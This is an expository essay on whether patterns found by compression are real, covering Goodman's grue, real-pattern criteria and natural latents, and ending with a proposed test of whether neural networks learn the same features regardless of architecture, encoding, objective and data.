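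The date in grue's definition makes grue seem more complicated than green, but it is needed only when the basic words of the language are "green" and "blue". Suppose the basic words are instead "grue" and "bleen", where bleen objects are blue if someone examines them before t and green otherwise. Then the definition of green mentions the date, because an object is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

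If t is one of about a million dates, specifying it takes 20 bits. In each language, the hypothesis stated in that language's own terms is therefore about 20 bits shorter than its rival, which makes its prior probability about a million times as high. The invariance theorem limits this difference but doesn't remove it. Examining more emeralds before t doesn't help either, since both hypotheses predict all of them correctly. Grue casts doubt on whether compression can tell us which pattern to extend to new cases, but not on whether the data have a pattern, since the observations are compressible in both languages. The cubic that agreed with f(x) = x at three points raised the same problem.

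What counts as noise can depend on which descriptions an observer considers. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, compares three descriptions of the string 0110111001101110, scoring each by the length of the repeated unit plus the number of wrong bits. Repeating 01 eight times scores 2 + 10 = 12, repeating 01101111 twice scores 8 + 2 = 10, and the verbatim copy scores 16. An observer with only these options would choose the second description and treat its two errors as noise. Repeating 01101110 twice would score 8 and leave no errors.

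Gładziejewski treats a string's compressibility as a mathematical fact, and holds that the best way to compress it depends on an agent's goals and limitations. The distinction is useful, but the mathematical fact also depends on the choice of language.

### Requiring predictions and independent evidence

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross turned Dennett's idea into a general account of what exists. Under their definition, which McAllister (2026) quotes in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, a real pattern must be projectible, meaning that one can use it to calculate things not yet observed. It must also carry information about some data more economically than a verbatim copy does, and no simpler real pattern may make it redundant.

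Projectibility rules out the language with a short name for frame F, because that name doesn't help to predict the next frame. It works less well against grue, because until t the grue hypothesis has the same record of successful predictions as the green one. Later observations can refute the grue hypothesis, but one can then define a similar property with a later date.

McAllister objects that projectibility depends on an arbitrary noise threshold. If 10% of the dots in one frame don't fit the bars, and 25% don't in the next, the bars are still there, and we have only learned that they can come with more noise. But a less arbitrary threshold is the point where half the dots are wrong. Predicting from the bars is then no better than guessing, and in Dennett's betting example it would no longer earn any money.

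In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman asks for more than successful prediction. He argues that scientists accept new objects when different kinds of measurement agree on them, which he calls triangulation. For example, the mathematician Henri Poincaré was persuaded that atoms exist because several independent methods agreed on the number of atoms in a sample.

By this standard, Dennett's main example, the Game of Life, is misleading. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Some groups of cells, called gliders, move across the grid, and you can predict what happens much faster by tracking them than by updating every cell. Ladyman points out that the states of the cells are the only evidence for a glider, whereas temperature, for instance, has effects in many different settings.

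Triangulation makes contrived languages harder to maintain. Someone who insists on grue would also have to redefine wavelengths and the chemistry of pigments so that everything changes together at t. This is logically possible, so triangulation doesn't fully answer Goodman. It works better against languages built around a single dataset, because they are unlikely to shorten descriptions of many independent datasets.

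Ladyman accepts that a pattern may exist only at some scales. The ideal gas laws describe a gas with three quantities instead of the roughly 10^23 needed to describe its particles, but they don't apply to a few particles in a vast space. Which description is useful depends partly on the observer's purpose, but whether it works depends on the world. Classical mechanics can treat a planet as a single point for some purposes, but it is useless for describing electrons.

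The same approach applies to language. Ladyman cites Ryan Nefdt's argument that languages are real patterns in the behaviour of some biological systems. If so, a language model's ability to compress text is evidence that the text contains such patterns, but not evidence that they are the rules in a linguist's grammar. Simple English questions, for instance, fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule. If a model's answers on new sentences, speakers' judgements and a formal grammar all supported the same rule, that would be better evidence for the rule than a short code for the training text.

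### Removing redundant patterns

In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez argue that the second condition in Ladyman and Ross's definition lets in too many patterns. Ladyman and Ross measure simplicity by logical depth, the number of steps that the shortest program for a string takes to produce it. Suñé and Martínez restate the definition using Kolmogorov complexity, so that a string P is a real pattern if it carries information about some dataset D and no simpler string suffices to reconstruct D. P carries information about D if the shortest program that outputs D is shorter when given P, that is, if K(D|P) < K(D).

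They then construct a dataset from three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, of 200 megabytes each. The dataset contains all three in order, followed by a copy of the whole sequence. It is 1,200 megabytes long, but its complexity is about 600 megabytes. A1 is a real pattern in these data because having it shortens the remaining program by 200 megabytes. Attaching another 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits to A1 gives a string Q. Q is half noise, but it shortens the program just as much as A1 does, and no string simpler than Q can reconstruct the dataset. Q therefore also counts as a real pattern.

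To exclude such cases, Suñé and Martínez call a pattern Q dispensable for a dataset D if some other pattern P satisfies both

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

In other words, P is simpler and already provides everything Q contributes to describing D. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset and is indispensable for that dataset. In the example, A1 makes Q dispensable. But Q would be indispensable for a dataset made of two copies of Q, and one can invent such a dataset for any random string. Suñé and Martínez therefore say the definition is interesting only for data from actual research, and leave open exactly which datasets qualify.

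McAllister criticizes Ladyman and Ross's condition for the opposite reason, that it allows only one real pattern per dataset. He seems to assume that every competing pattern encodes the whole dataset. On Suñé and Martínez's reading, partial patterns such as A1, A2 and A3 can all be real at once.

Suñé and Martínez's own definition still depends on the choice of universal machine. They reply by appealing to the invariance theorem. This works well in their example, where each random string contains 1.6 billion bits, so an interpreter of 100,000 bits makes almost no difference. The reply is weak for short patterns, because the definition contains an exact equality and a strict inequality, and a change of a few bits can affect either.

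A universal machine with A1 built in can change the result even for the large dataset. If programs can call up A1 with a short command, the shortest program for the dataset is about 400 megabytes long whether or not it receives A1 as an input. A1 then carries almost no information about this dataset or any other, so it is no longer a real pattern, except perhaps by a few bits. Suñé and Martínez cite the view that such biases are negligible if the machine is small enough. Requiring a small machine would exclude one with 200 megabytes built in, but measuring a machine's size also requires a language for describing it.

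### Charging for the interpretation

High-level models are much simpler than the systems they describe, and Dennett treats them as compressed descriptions. Tyler Millhouse argues in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) that the practice of data science complicates this interpretation and undermines the traditional justification for real patterns.

A model can leave out details that a compressed file would let us recover. For example, we can't work out the positions of a gas's particles from its pressure, volume and temperature. Adding that detail back to describe the gas exactly would take far more space than the model. Dennett allows for inexact descriptions, and says that frames A and C have the same pattern if we care only that both are bar code with 25% noise. But deciding which details to ignore is then part of finding the pattern, and we can no longer explain why the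 pattern is real by pointing to a shorter description of the full data.

Millhouse has also proposed a different criterion, which the Santa Fe Institute summarizes as saying that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation needed to find it. His example of a spurious pattern is a signal correlated with social perspective-taking that researchers found in MRI scans of a dead salmon. They scanned the fish to warn neuroscientists against overinterpreting their data.

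Millhouse measures the complexity of an interpretation by the length of a program that computes it. With no limit on length, one could interpret a rock as playing chess with a table that assigns a chess position to each of its successive states. The table would have to contain the whole game, so the chess would come from the interpretation, not the rock.

This idea suits features in neural networks, since researchers need a method to read them out of the activations. At 16 bits per weight, specifying a direction in a layer of 1,000 units takes 16,000 bits, while specifying a separate network with a million weights takes 16 million bits. Recovering a feature with only a direction is therefore much better evidence that the feature was already in the layer than recovering it with the separate network.

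Millhouse regards the choice of universal machine as harmless in practice. It is harmless for the comparison above, because a 100,000-bit translator is far too short to close the gap. But this translator is longer than the description of the direction itself, so changing the machine could reverse the order of two simple interpretations. It could also easily reverse a 20-bit difference between green and grue.

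### Could every pattern be real?

McAllister argues that every pattern is real. Any dataset is the sum of any pattern of the same length and a remainder. For example, the dataset 01010101 is the sum of the pattern 00110011 and the remainder 01100110, if we add digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0. If only some patterns correspond to structures in the world, some objective feature of the data has to distinguish them from the rest. He argues that neither projectibility nor economy of description does this.

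Scientists find several patterns in the same data. In McAllister's example, the sea surface is around 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because of the Earth's rotation. Variations in gravity make it about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and other factors cause regional differences, such as the 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. For someone studying the Earth's rotation, the smaller differences are noise. Noise can also become useful later. Astrophysicists ignored the traces of atmospheric ozone in their measurements of starlight, but Elizabeth Griffin reanalyzed them to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

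McAllister's main objection to economy of description is that it depends on the noise in a particular dataset. Suppose a structure in the world causes a pattern that gives the shortest description of an experiment's results. Changing the other causes at work could produce results for which an unrelated pattern gives a shorter description, even though the structure still has the same effect. Similarly, the program starts from the same bars in frames D and F, but the bars shorten the description only in D.

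This objection partly reflects a different idea of what a pattern is. Dennett thinks a pattern must be something that an observer could in principle recognize, so he accepts that frame F has none. McAllister thinks a pattern is any component of the data, and that even one that doesn't shorten the description can be evidence of a cause. By that standard, 00110011 is a pattern in 01010101.

The step to "all patterns are real" is harder to accept. McAllister reasons that since the world causes the whole dataset, some set of causes must be responsible for each component. But if a customer buys two items for 3 and 7 euros, the total of 10 euros is also 4 plus 6, although neither item cost 4 or 6 euros. The prices determine the total without giving every possible part of it a separate cause. McAllister leaves open whether one structure can cause many patterns. If it can, we can't tell which patterns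 correspond to different structures just by calling them all real.

### Three positions on observer-dependent patterns

One response to these difficulties is that patterns exist only for observers. Dennett attributes a view of this kind to Richard Rorty. On this view, if a convolutional network and a transformer compress the same data using different regularities, each has its own patterns, and there is no further question about which are real. This fits the finding that shuffling pixels hides patterns from a convolutional network but makes no difference to a fully connected one.

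Observers can't decide which patterns will work on new data. Dennett compares sailing the Maine coast with a nautical chart of it to sailing there with a road map of Kansas. The chart works better because it represents the coast accurately. Followers of astrology have an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has become rich by betting on them. Similarly, no architecture lets a network predict random labels on new data.

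Another position, close to Dennett's own, is that a pattern is real if some possible observer could use it, though each observer finds only some patterns. Two architectures can therefore use different regularities that are both real. For instance, an animal's fur and its outline can each help to predict its label, whichever one a network uses. But not every extrapolation is correct. Of the two rules for forming questions, only the hierarchical one also works for more complex English sentences.

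Without a limit on the possible observers, however, this position makes every finite string patterned, because some language has a short name for it. One possible limit is to add the length of the language's description to the length of the compressed string, as a two-part code does with its model. Fewer than 2^(m+1) languages have descriptions of at most m bits, and each can shorten at most a fraction 2^−j of all frames by more than j bits. So at most one random frame in 2^k can be shortened by more than m + 1 + k bits in any of these languages. With m = 100 and k = 20, at most about one random frame in a million could be shortened by more than 121 bits.

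Bars with exceptions at 10% of the dots save several hundred bits, so they easily pass this test in a language that takes 100 bits to describe. The language with a one-bit name for frame F fails, because its description has to include frame F. We still have to choose a language for describing the languages, but this choice matters only for patterns whose savings are close to the limit. The test concerns patterns in existing data, so we can't use it to decide whether to expect green or blue emeralds after t.

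On the strictest view, only patterns robust across description languages are real. For example, a regularity that a convolutional network can use to compress the data doesn't count if a transformer can't use it too, and vice versa. Researchers have tried to identify robust patterns in advance by looking for natural latents, which are variables that one can still recover when any one part of a system is missing.

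Requiring a real pattern to be compressible on every universal machine is too strict, because no pattern in a single frame would qualify. One can build a universal machine that runs a program only if it begins with 10,000 zeros, and on this machine no frame has a description shorter than 900 bits. Using a smaller class of learners can still rule out patterns that all but the least capable learner use. If the class included the transformers that failed on arithmetic-coded text, the regularities they missed would not count as real, although transformers of the same size found them in ordinary tokens.

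Agreement between learners is therefore better treated as evidence that a pattern is real than as a requirement for it to be real. A pattern is less likely to be an artefact of one learner if many different learners can use it, but a pattern that only one learner can use may still predict new data.

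## What would show that a learned feature does not depend on the learner?

No finite experiment can show that every possible learner would find a feature, but a theorem covers a wide class of learners. If each of two parts of the data is enough to determine a feature, then any learner that predicts correctly and fully accounts for how the parts are related has the information to compute that feature. Trained networks meet these conditions only roughly, and they may learn the same feature for other reasons. A stronger test would vary the architecture, input encoding, objective and data source separately, and check whether the feature still serves the same function.

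### Natural latents

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations, such as temperature in a model of how gas molecules move. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner's latents are a function of another's. Their learners, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observations, X1 and X2, but may use different latents to explain them.

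A latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent given the latent, so someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X2 from X1.
- Redundancy: X1 alone determines the latent, and so does X2 alone.

This redundancy condition requires that the latent be recoverable from every single part. With two parts, this is the same as requiring that the latent be recoverable after either part is removed. With more parts, it is stricter than requiring recovery after any one part is removed.

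Temperature is approximately natural for two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Either chunk gives a precise estimate of it, and the detailed motions in the two chunks are otherwise almost unrelated.

Some data have no good natural latent. Suppose X1 and X2 are fair bits that agree 90% of the time. The only latent that can be computed exactly from either bit alone is a constant, which explains none of the 0.53 bits of information that X1 and X2 share. Using X1 as the latent explains all of it, but someone who has only X2 would need another 0.47 bits on average to know X1.

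### Why one latent determines another

The central theorem is that any latent M that satisfies mediation determines any latent R that satisfies redundancy. M must contain all the information that X1 and X2 share, and this includes R because X1 and X2 each contain R.

The theorem also holds approximately. Write H(R|M) for the average number of bits needed to state R to someone who knows M. Suppose that H(R|X1) is at most ε1, that H(R|X2) is at most ε2, and that X1 and X2 still share at most ε_med bits given M. The bound then takes two steps:

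1. Given M, X1 provides at most ε_med bits about X2. Since X2 fixes R to within ε2 bits, X1 provides at most ε_med + ε2 bits about R.
2. Someone who knows both M and X1 needs at most ε1 more bits to state R.

Together these give

H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + ε1 + ε2.

Bob's latent satisfies mediation by assumption, so it determines Alice's if hers is natural. If both are natural, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Bob could use X1 or X2 itself as his latent, because either one trivially satisfies mediation. For Bob's latent to determine Alice's whichever he uses, X1 and X2 must each determine hers, which is the redundancy condition.

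### Two thousand coin flips

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that a person who has seen only the second batch needs, on average, 0.058 more bits of information to know which side came up more often in the first. The table compares this majority with other possible latents. Its other nonzero figures are approximations based on the normal distribution.

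| Latent | Bits the batches still share | Bits needed to state the latent after seeing one batch |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.9 | 0 |
| majority side in the first batch | 2.9 | 0 or 0.058, depending on the batch |
| which tenth of the range contains the bias | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| the exact bias | 0 | unlimited |

The exact bias satisfies mediation, but no finite number of flips determines it exactly. The majority is nearly redundant but explains only a quarter of what the batches share. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent only at limited precision, and more flips allow greater precision.

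The majority isn't a natural latent, but the theorem still applies to it. Someone who knows the exact bias needs at most 0.058 more bits to determine the majority, because the bias satisfies mediation exactly and the first batch fixes the majority. This matters for neural networks because one feature among thousands will not explain everything that two parts of a text or image share. Redundancy alone guarantees that a learner with a complete explanation can recover such a feature.

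The size of the parts also matters. Any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a die give nearly the same estimate of its bias, but you can learn very little about it from a single roll. Wentworth and Lorell's error bound grows with the number of parts, so they recommend treating the rolls as two blocks of 500.

### When learners make different predictions

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the observations. With finite data, differences in architecture can break this assumption. For instance, after one example with 40 symbols, LSTMs counted and transformers memorized, so their predictions agreed for 40 symbols but differed for 45.

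A small difference between two learners' predictions can lead to a large difference between their latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that receives a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^−50, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction. Yet Alice has a natural latent that contains all million bits, while Bob has one that contains nothing. Both latents satisfy the naturality conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

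If the channel copies its input, Alice's code for the input and output takes about a million bits, and Bob's takes only 50 more. Nearly equal code lengths therefore don't guarantee similar latents. But more data can remove this disagreement. If the channel always behaves the same way, one matching input and output would convince Bob that it copies.

The post considers three remedies: measuring the closeness of predictions differently, requiring latents to be robust to small updates, or defining natural latents using the true distribution of the data instead of each learner's predictions. A commenter suggests that a realistic learner would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis about the channel, so Alice and Bob could share both latents while disagreeing about which one applies.

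### When learners divide the data differently

Alice and Bob also have to agree on what X1 and X2 are. If two switches always show the same random bit, that bit is a natural latent. We can also describe the pair, without losing information, by whether the switches differ and what the second one shows. The first part of this description is always "no", so the two parts share no information and the natural latent is empty.

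Alice might compare the left half of an image with the right half. The two halves share information about lighting and colour, but each may contain objects that the other lacks. Bob might divide the image into a fine checkerboard and compare the black squares with the white ones. Each set of squares covers the whole picture, so the broad layout is redundant for Bob but not for Alice. Shuffling the pixels in a fixed way, or cutting the image into patches differently, can change the parts in this way.

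The choice of text encoding can have a larger effect. Either half of a long article is usually enough to identify its topic, but if the article is stored as an arithmetic code, the second half of the code is hard to interpret without the first. If the compression were perfect, the two halves of the code would be independent and their only natural latent would be empty, although anyone with the decoder could recover the whole article from both halves together.

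Defining the parts in the original data can avoid some of these problems. For example, two language models with different tokenizers can both assign probabilities to the characters in the first and second halves of an article. The parts are then the same for both models, though the features the models learned may still differ.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Natural latents belong to a broader research programme on what John Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which disputes the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that there are relatively low-dimensional summaries of information relevant to prediction, and that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on them. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separate the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information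 describes those abstractions well. The second claim could be false even if the first is true.

Chan and colleagues objected that the theorems available in 2023 often dealt with infinite limits, which can miss information that matters only nearby. For example, a gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise makes it irrelevant in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem answers this objection by giving error bounds for finite parts.

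Chan and colleagues' objection about how to divide a system still applies. In their example, two particles are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. The positions contain redundant information, but they say the redundancy disappears if one describes the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, which is sensible for many physical systems, but their theorem doesn't specify that division.

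Another objection is that the theorem guarantees that a translation between Alice's latent and Bob's exists, but not that it is short or fast. Some functions lose no information and are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. If Bob's latent is such a function of Alice's, it determines hers completely, but no practical computation can recover hers from it. A linear classifier might therefore fail to find a feature that is present according to the theorem.

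The theory also doesn't divide the shared information into individual features. A gear's temperature and speed of rotation are both redundant, but so is any combination of the two. Similarly, separate units for shape and colour are equivalent under the theorem to units for their sum and difference, so the theorem can't explain why many learners would have a feature for shape.

Finally, Chan and colleagues pointed out that no theorem showed that selection or training produces natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell still offer only informal arguments. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity may tend to use it to predict one part from another. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system with unreliable inputs may tend to track it. Both arguments are plausible, but we cannot use either to predict what a convolutional network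 or a transformer will learn from a given dataset.

### Natural latents for programs

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with Kolmogorov complexity. A customer and a bartender each look for short programs that generate the drinks they have seen. They want to know whether they will agree on what counts as the same kind of drink.

Each description consists of a shared string and a separate string for each drink. For mediation, the shared string plus all the separate strings must be close to the shortest description of the whole collection. For redundancy, the shared string plus any one separate string must be close to the shortest description of that drink alone. If M satisfies mediation to within ε bits and R satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits, then

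K(R|M) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)).

Here x is the whole collection, and K(R|M) is the length of the shortest program that computes R from M. The O means the bound holds up to a constant factor, so it doesn't give a definite number of bits.

The proof assumes that the customer and the bartender use the same machine. According to a footnote, one can allow different machines by adding the translation constant (the length of a program that simulates one on the other) to the error term ε.

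Suppose two strings begin with the same million random bits and continue with different random bits. On an ordinary machine, the shared million bits are a natural latent. On a machine that has them built in, a short command can produce them, so the latent is almost empty. The ordinary machine would need a translator of about a million bits to turn that command back into the shared bits, which makes the guarantee useless.

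Translators between common programming languages are much shorter than that, but they could still be far longer than the description of one kind of drink. The post reduces this problem by letting both learners use background knowledge, provided each expects the other to have it too. According to a review, the post lacks rigorous examples and an existence proof, so it is unclear how often real data have natural latents of this kind.

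### When agreement is weak evidence

Without a guarantee that a feature does not depend on the learner, one can look for the same feature in several trained networks. The strength of this evidence depends on what else the networks have in common. Suppose two networks would both have a feature 95% of the time if it reflected the source of the data, and 90% of the time if it were only an artefact of their shared training method. Finding it in both multiplies the odds that it reflects the source by only 1.06. If the two learners were so different that an artefact would appear in both only 5% of the time, the factor would be 19.

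The networks in the convergence studies often share training data or an architecture family. A shared bias can also make learners with different architectures miss the same patterns, as when both LSTMs and transformers struggle to use distant context. Conversely, failing to find the same feature in two networks doesn't show that architecture caused the difference. In a 2023 study cited by Chan and colleagues, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. The networks learned different representations even with the same architecture and data order.

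Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even if the measurements of convergence were beyond dispute, they would not show that networks are in contact with one underlying reality. They rely on what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. Its causes alone don't settle whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always right. Two networks could respond to these animals in the same way, and so have perfectly aligned representations, and it would still be unclear which of the two they represent.

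Landau and Keren accept a weaker form of the convergence claim, that networks develop similar useful structures or a shared statistical model of their data. For stronger claims about what a network represents, they want researchers to identify the internal states involved and show how other parts of the network use them and how they contribute to success or failure. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argues that states can acquire such functions through learning as well as evolution.

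Their argument applies most directly to claims about what a feature represents. Researchers can show that a feature is the same for every learner in a stated class without settling what it represents. But the disjunction problem also matters for this narrower claim, because two features may coincide on the test data and differ elsewhere. Researchers therefore need examples that distinguish the possible meanings.

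### A stronger test

One example is a language model's feature for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In "The keys are missing", either "keys" or "are" is enough to determine the number, so the feature is redundant. The redundancy is only approximate in English, because some verb forms, such as "vanished", are the same for singular and plural subjects. The feature also fails to mediate between the noun and the verb, because the noun helps predict the verb's meaning even when the number is known.

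A test could vary four aspects of the learner:

| What varies | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| architecture | transformer | recurrent network |
| input encoding | subword tokens | bytes |
| objective | predict what comes next | fill in hidden text |
| data source | novels | transcripts of conversations |

The settings combine to give 16 kinds of learner. Training each with three random seeds would produce 48 networks and show how much features vary when only the seed changes. Researchers should compare networks that handle ordinary sentences about equally well, and record how much data each one needed. Otherwise, they could mistake a network that hasn't learned the feature yet for one that learned something else.

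They could then make three measurements:

- Translation. Fit a linear map from one network's activations to the feature in another, and test it on new sentences. Activations at the ends of words are comparable even if the tokenizers differ. The map should be short, and it should work much better than one fitted to an untrained network.
- Intervention. Change the feature in one network from plural to singular and see whether it now prefers "is" to "are". Then use the map to make the corresponding change in another network. A random change of the same size should have much less effect.
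- Prediction on new data. Test sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing", in which the subject is plural but the nearest noun is singular. If the training data left the rule open, some learners may have a feature for the number of the nearest noun instead.

Intervening on the feature is necessary because a feature readable from the activations may not affect the output. Intervening also provides some of the causal evidence that Landau and Keren ask for. The new sentences are a practical version of the disjunction problem, since they separate two features that normally coincide.

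### Which parts researchers have tried

Researchers have carried out several parts of this test. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba, which came close to changing only the architecture. However, they matched features by correlation and didn't check whether changing matched features had the same effect in both models.

Experiments on input encoding have mostly measured accuracy or loss. *Convergent Evolution* also compared how models represent numbers. All its model types shared a periodic pattern, but a test based only on that pattern would have overstated how similar their representations were.

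Stitching directly tests translation, but Bansal and colleagues only stitched together networks from the same architecture family. Ahuja and colleagues changed the training objective and used new sentences that distinguished between two rules, but they intervened only within single networks.

The data source is harder to vary on its own. Models of images and models of captions, for example, also differ in input encoding and objective. In their brain study, Conwell and colleagues varied the training images separately, but they didn't test whether one network could use another's features.

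New texts are not fully independent if people copied them from the same sources or wrote them under the same conventions. For features of physical objects, researchers could use different instruments, such as cameras and depth sensors, to record different scenes. Quirks of one dataset would then be a less likely explanation for a shared feature. Researchers would still need some scenes recorded by both instruments to test translation, but they could keep these out of training.
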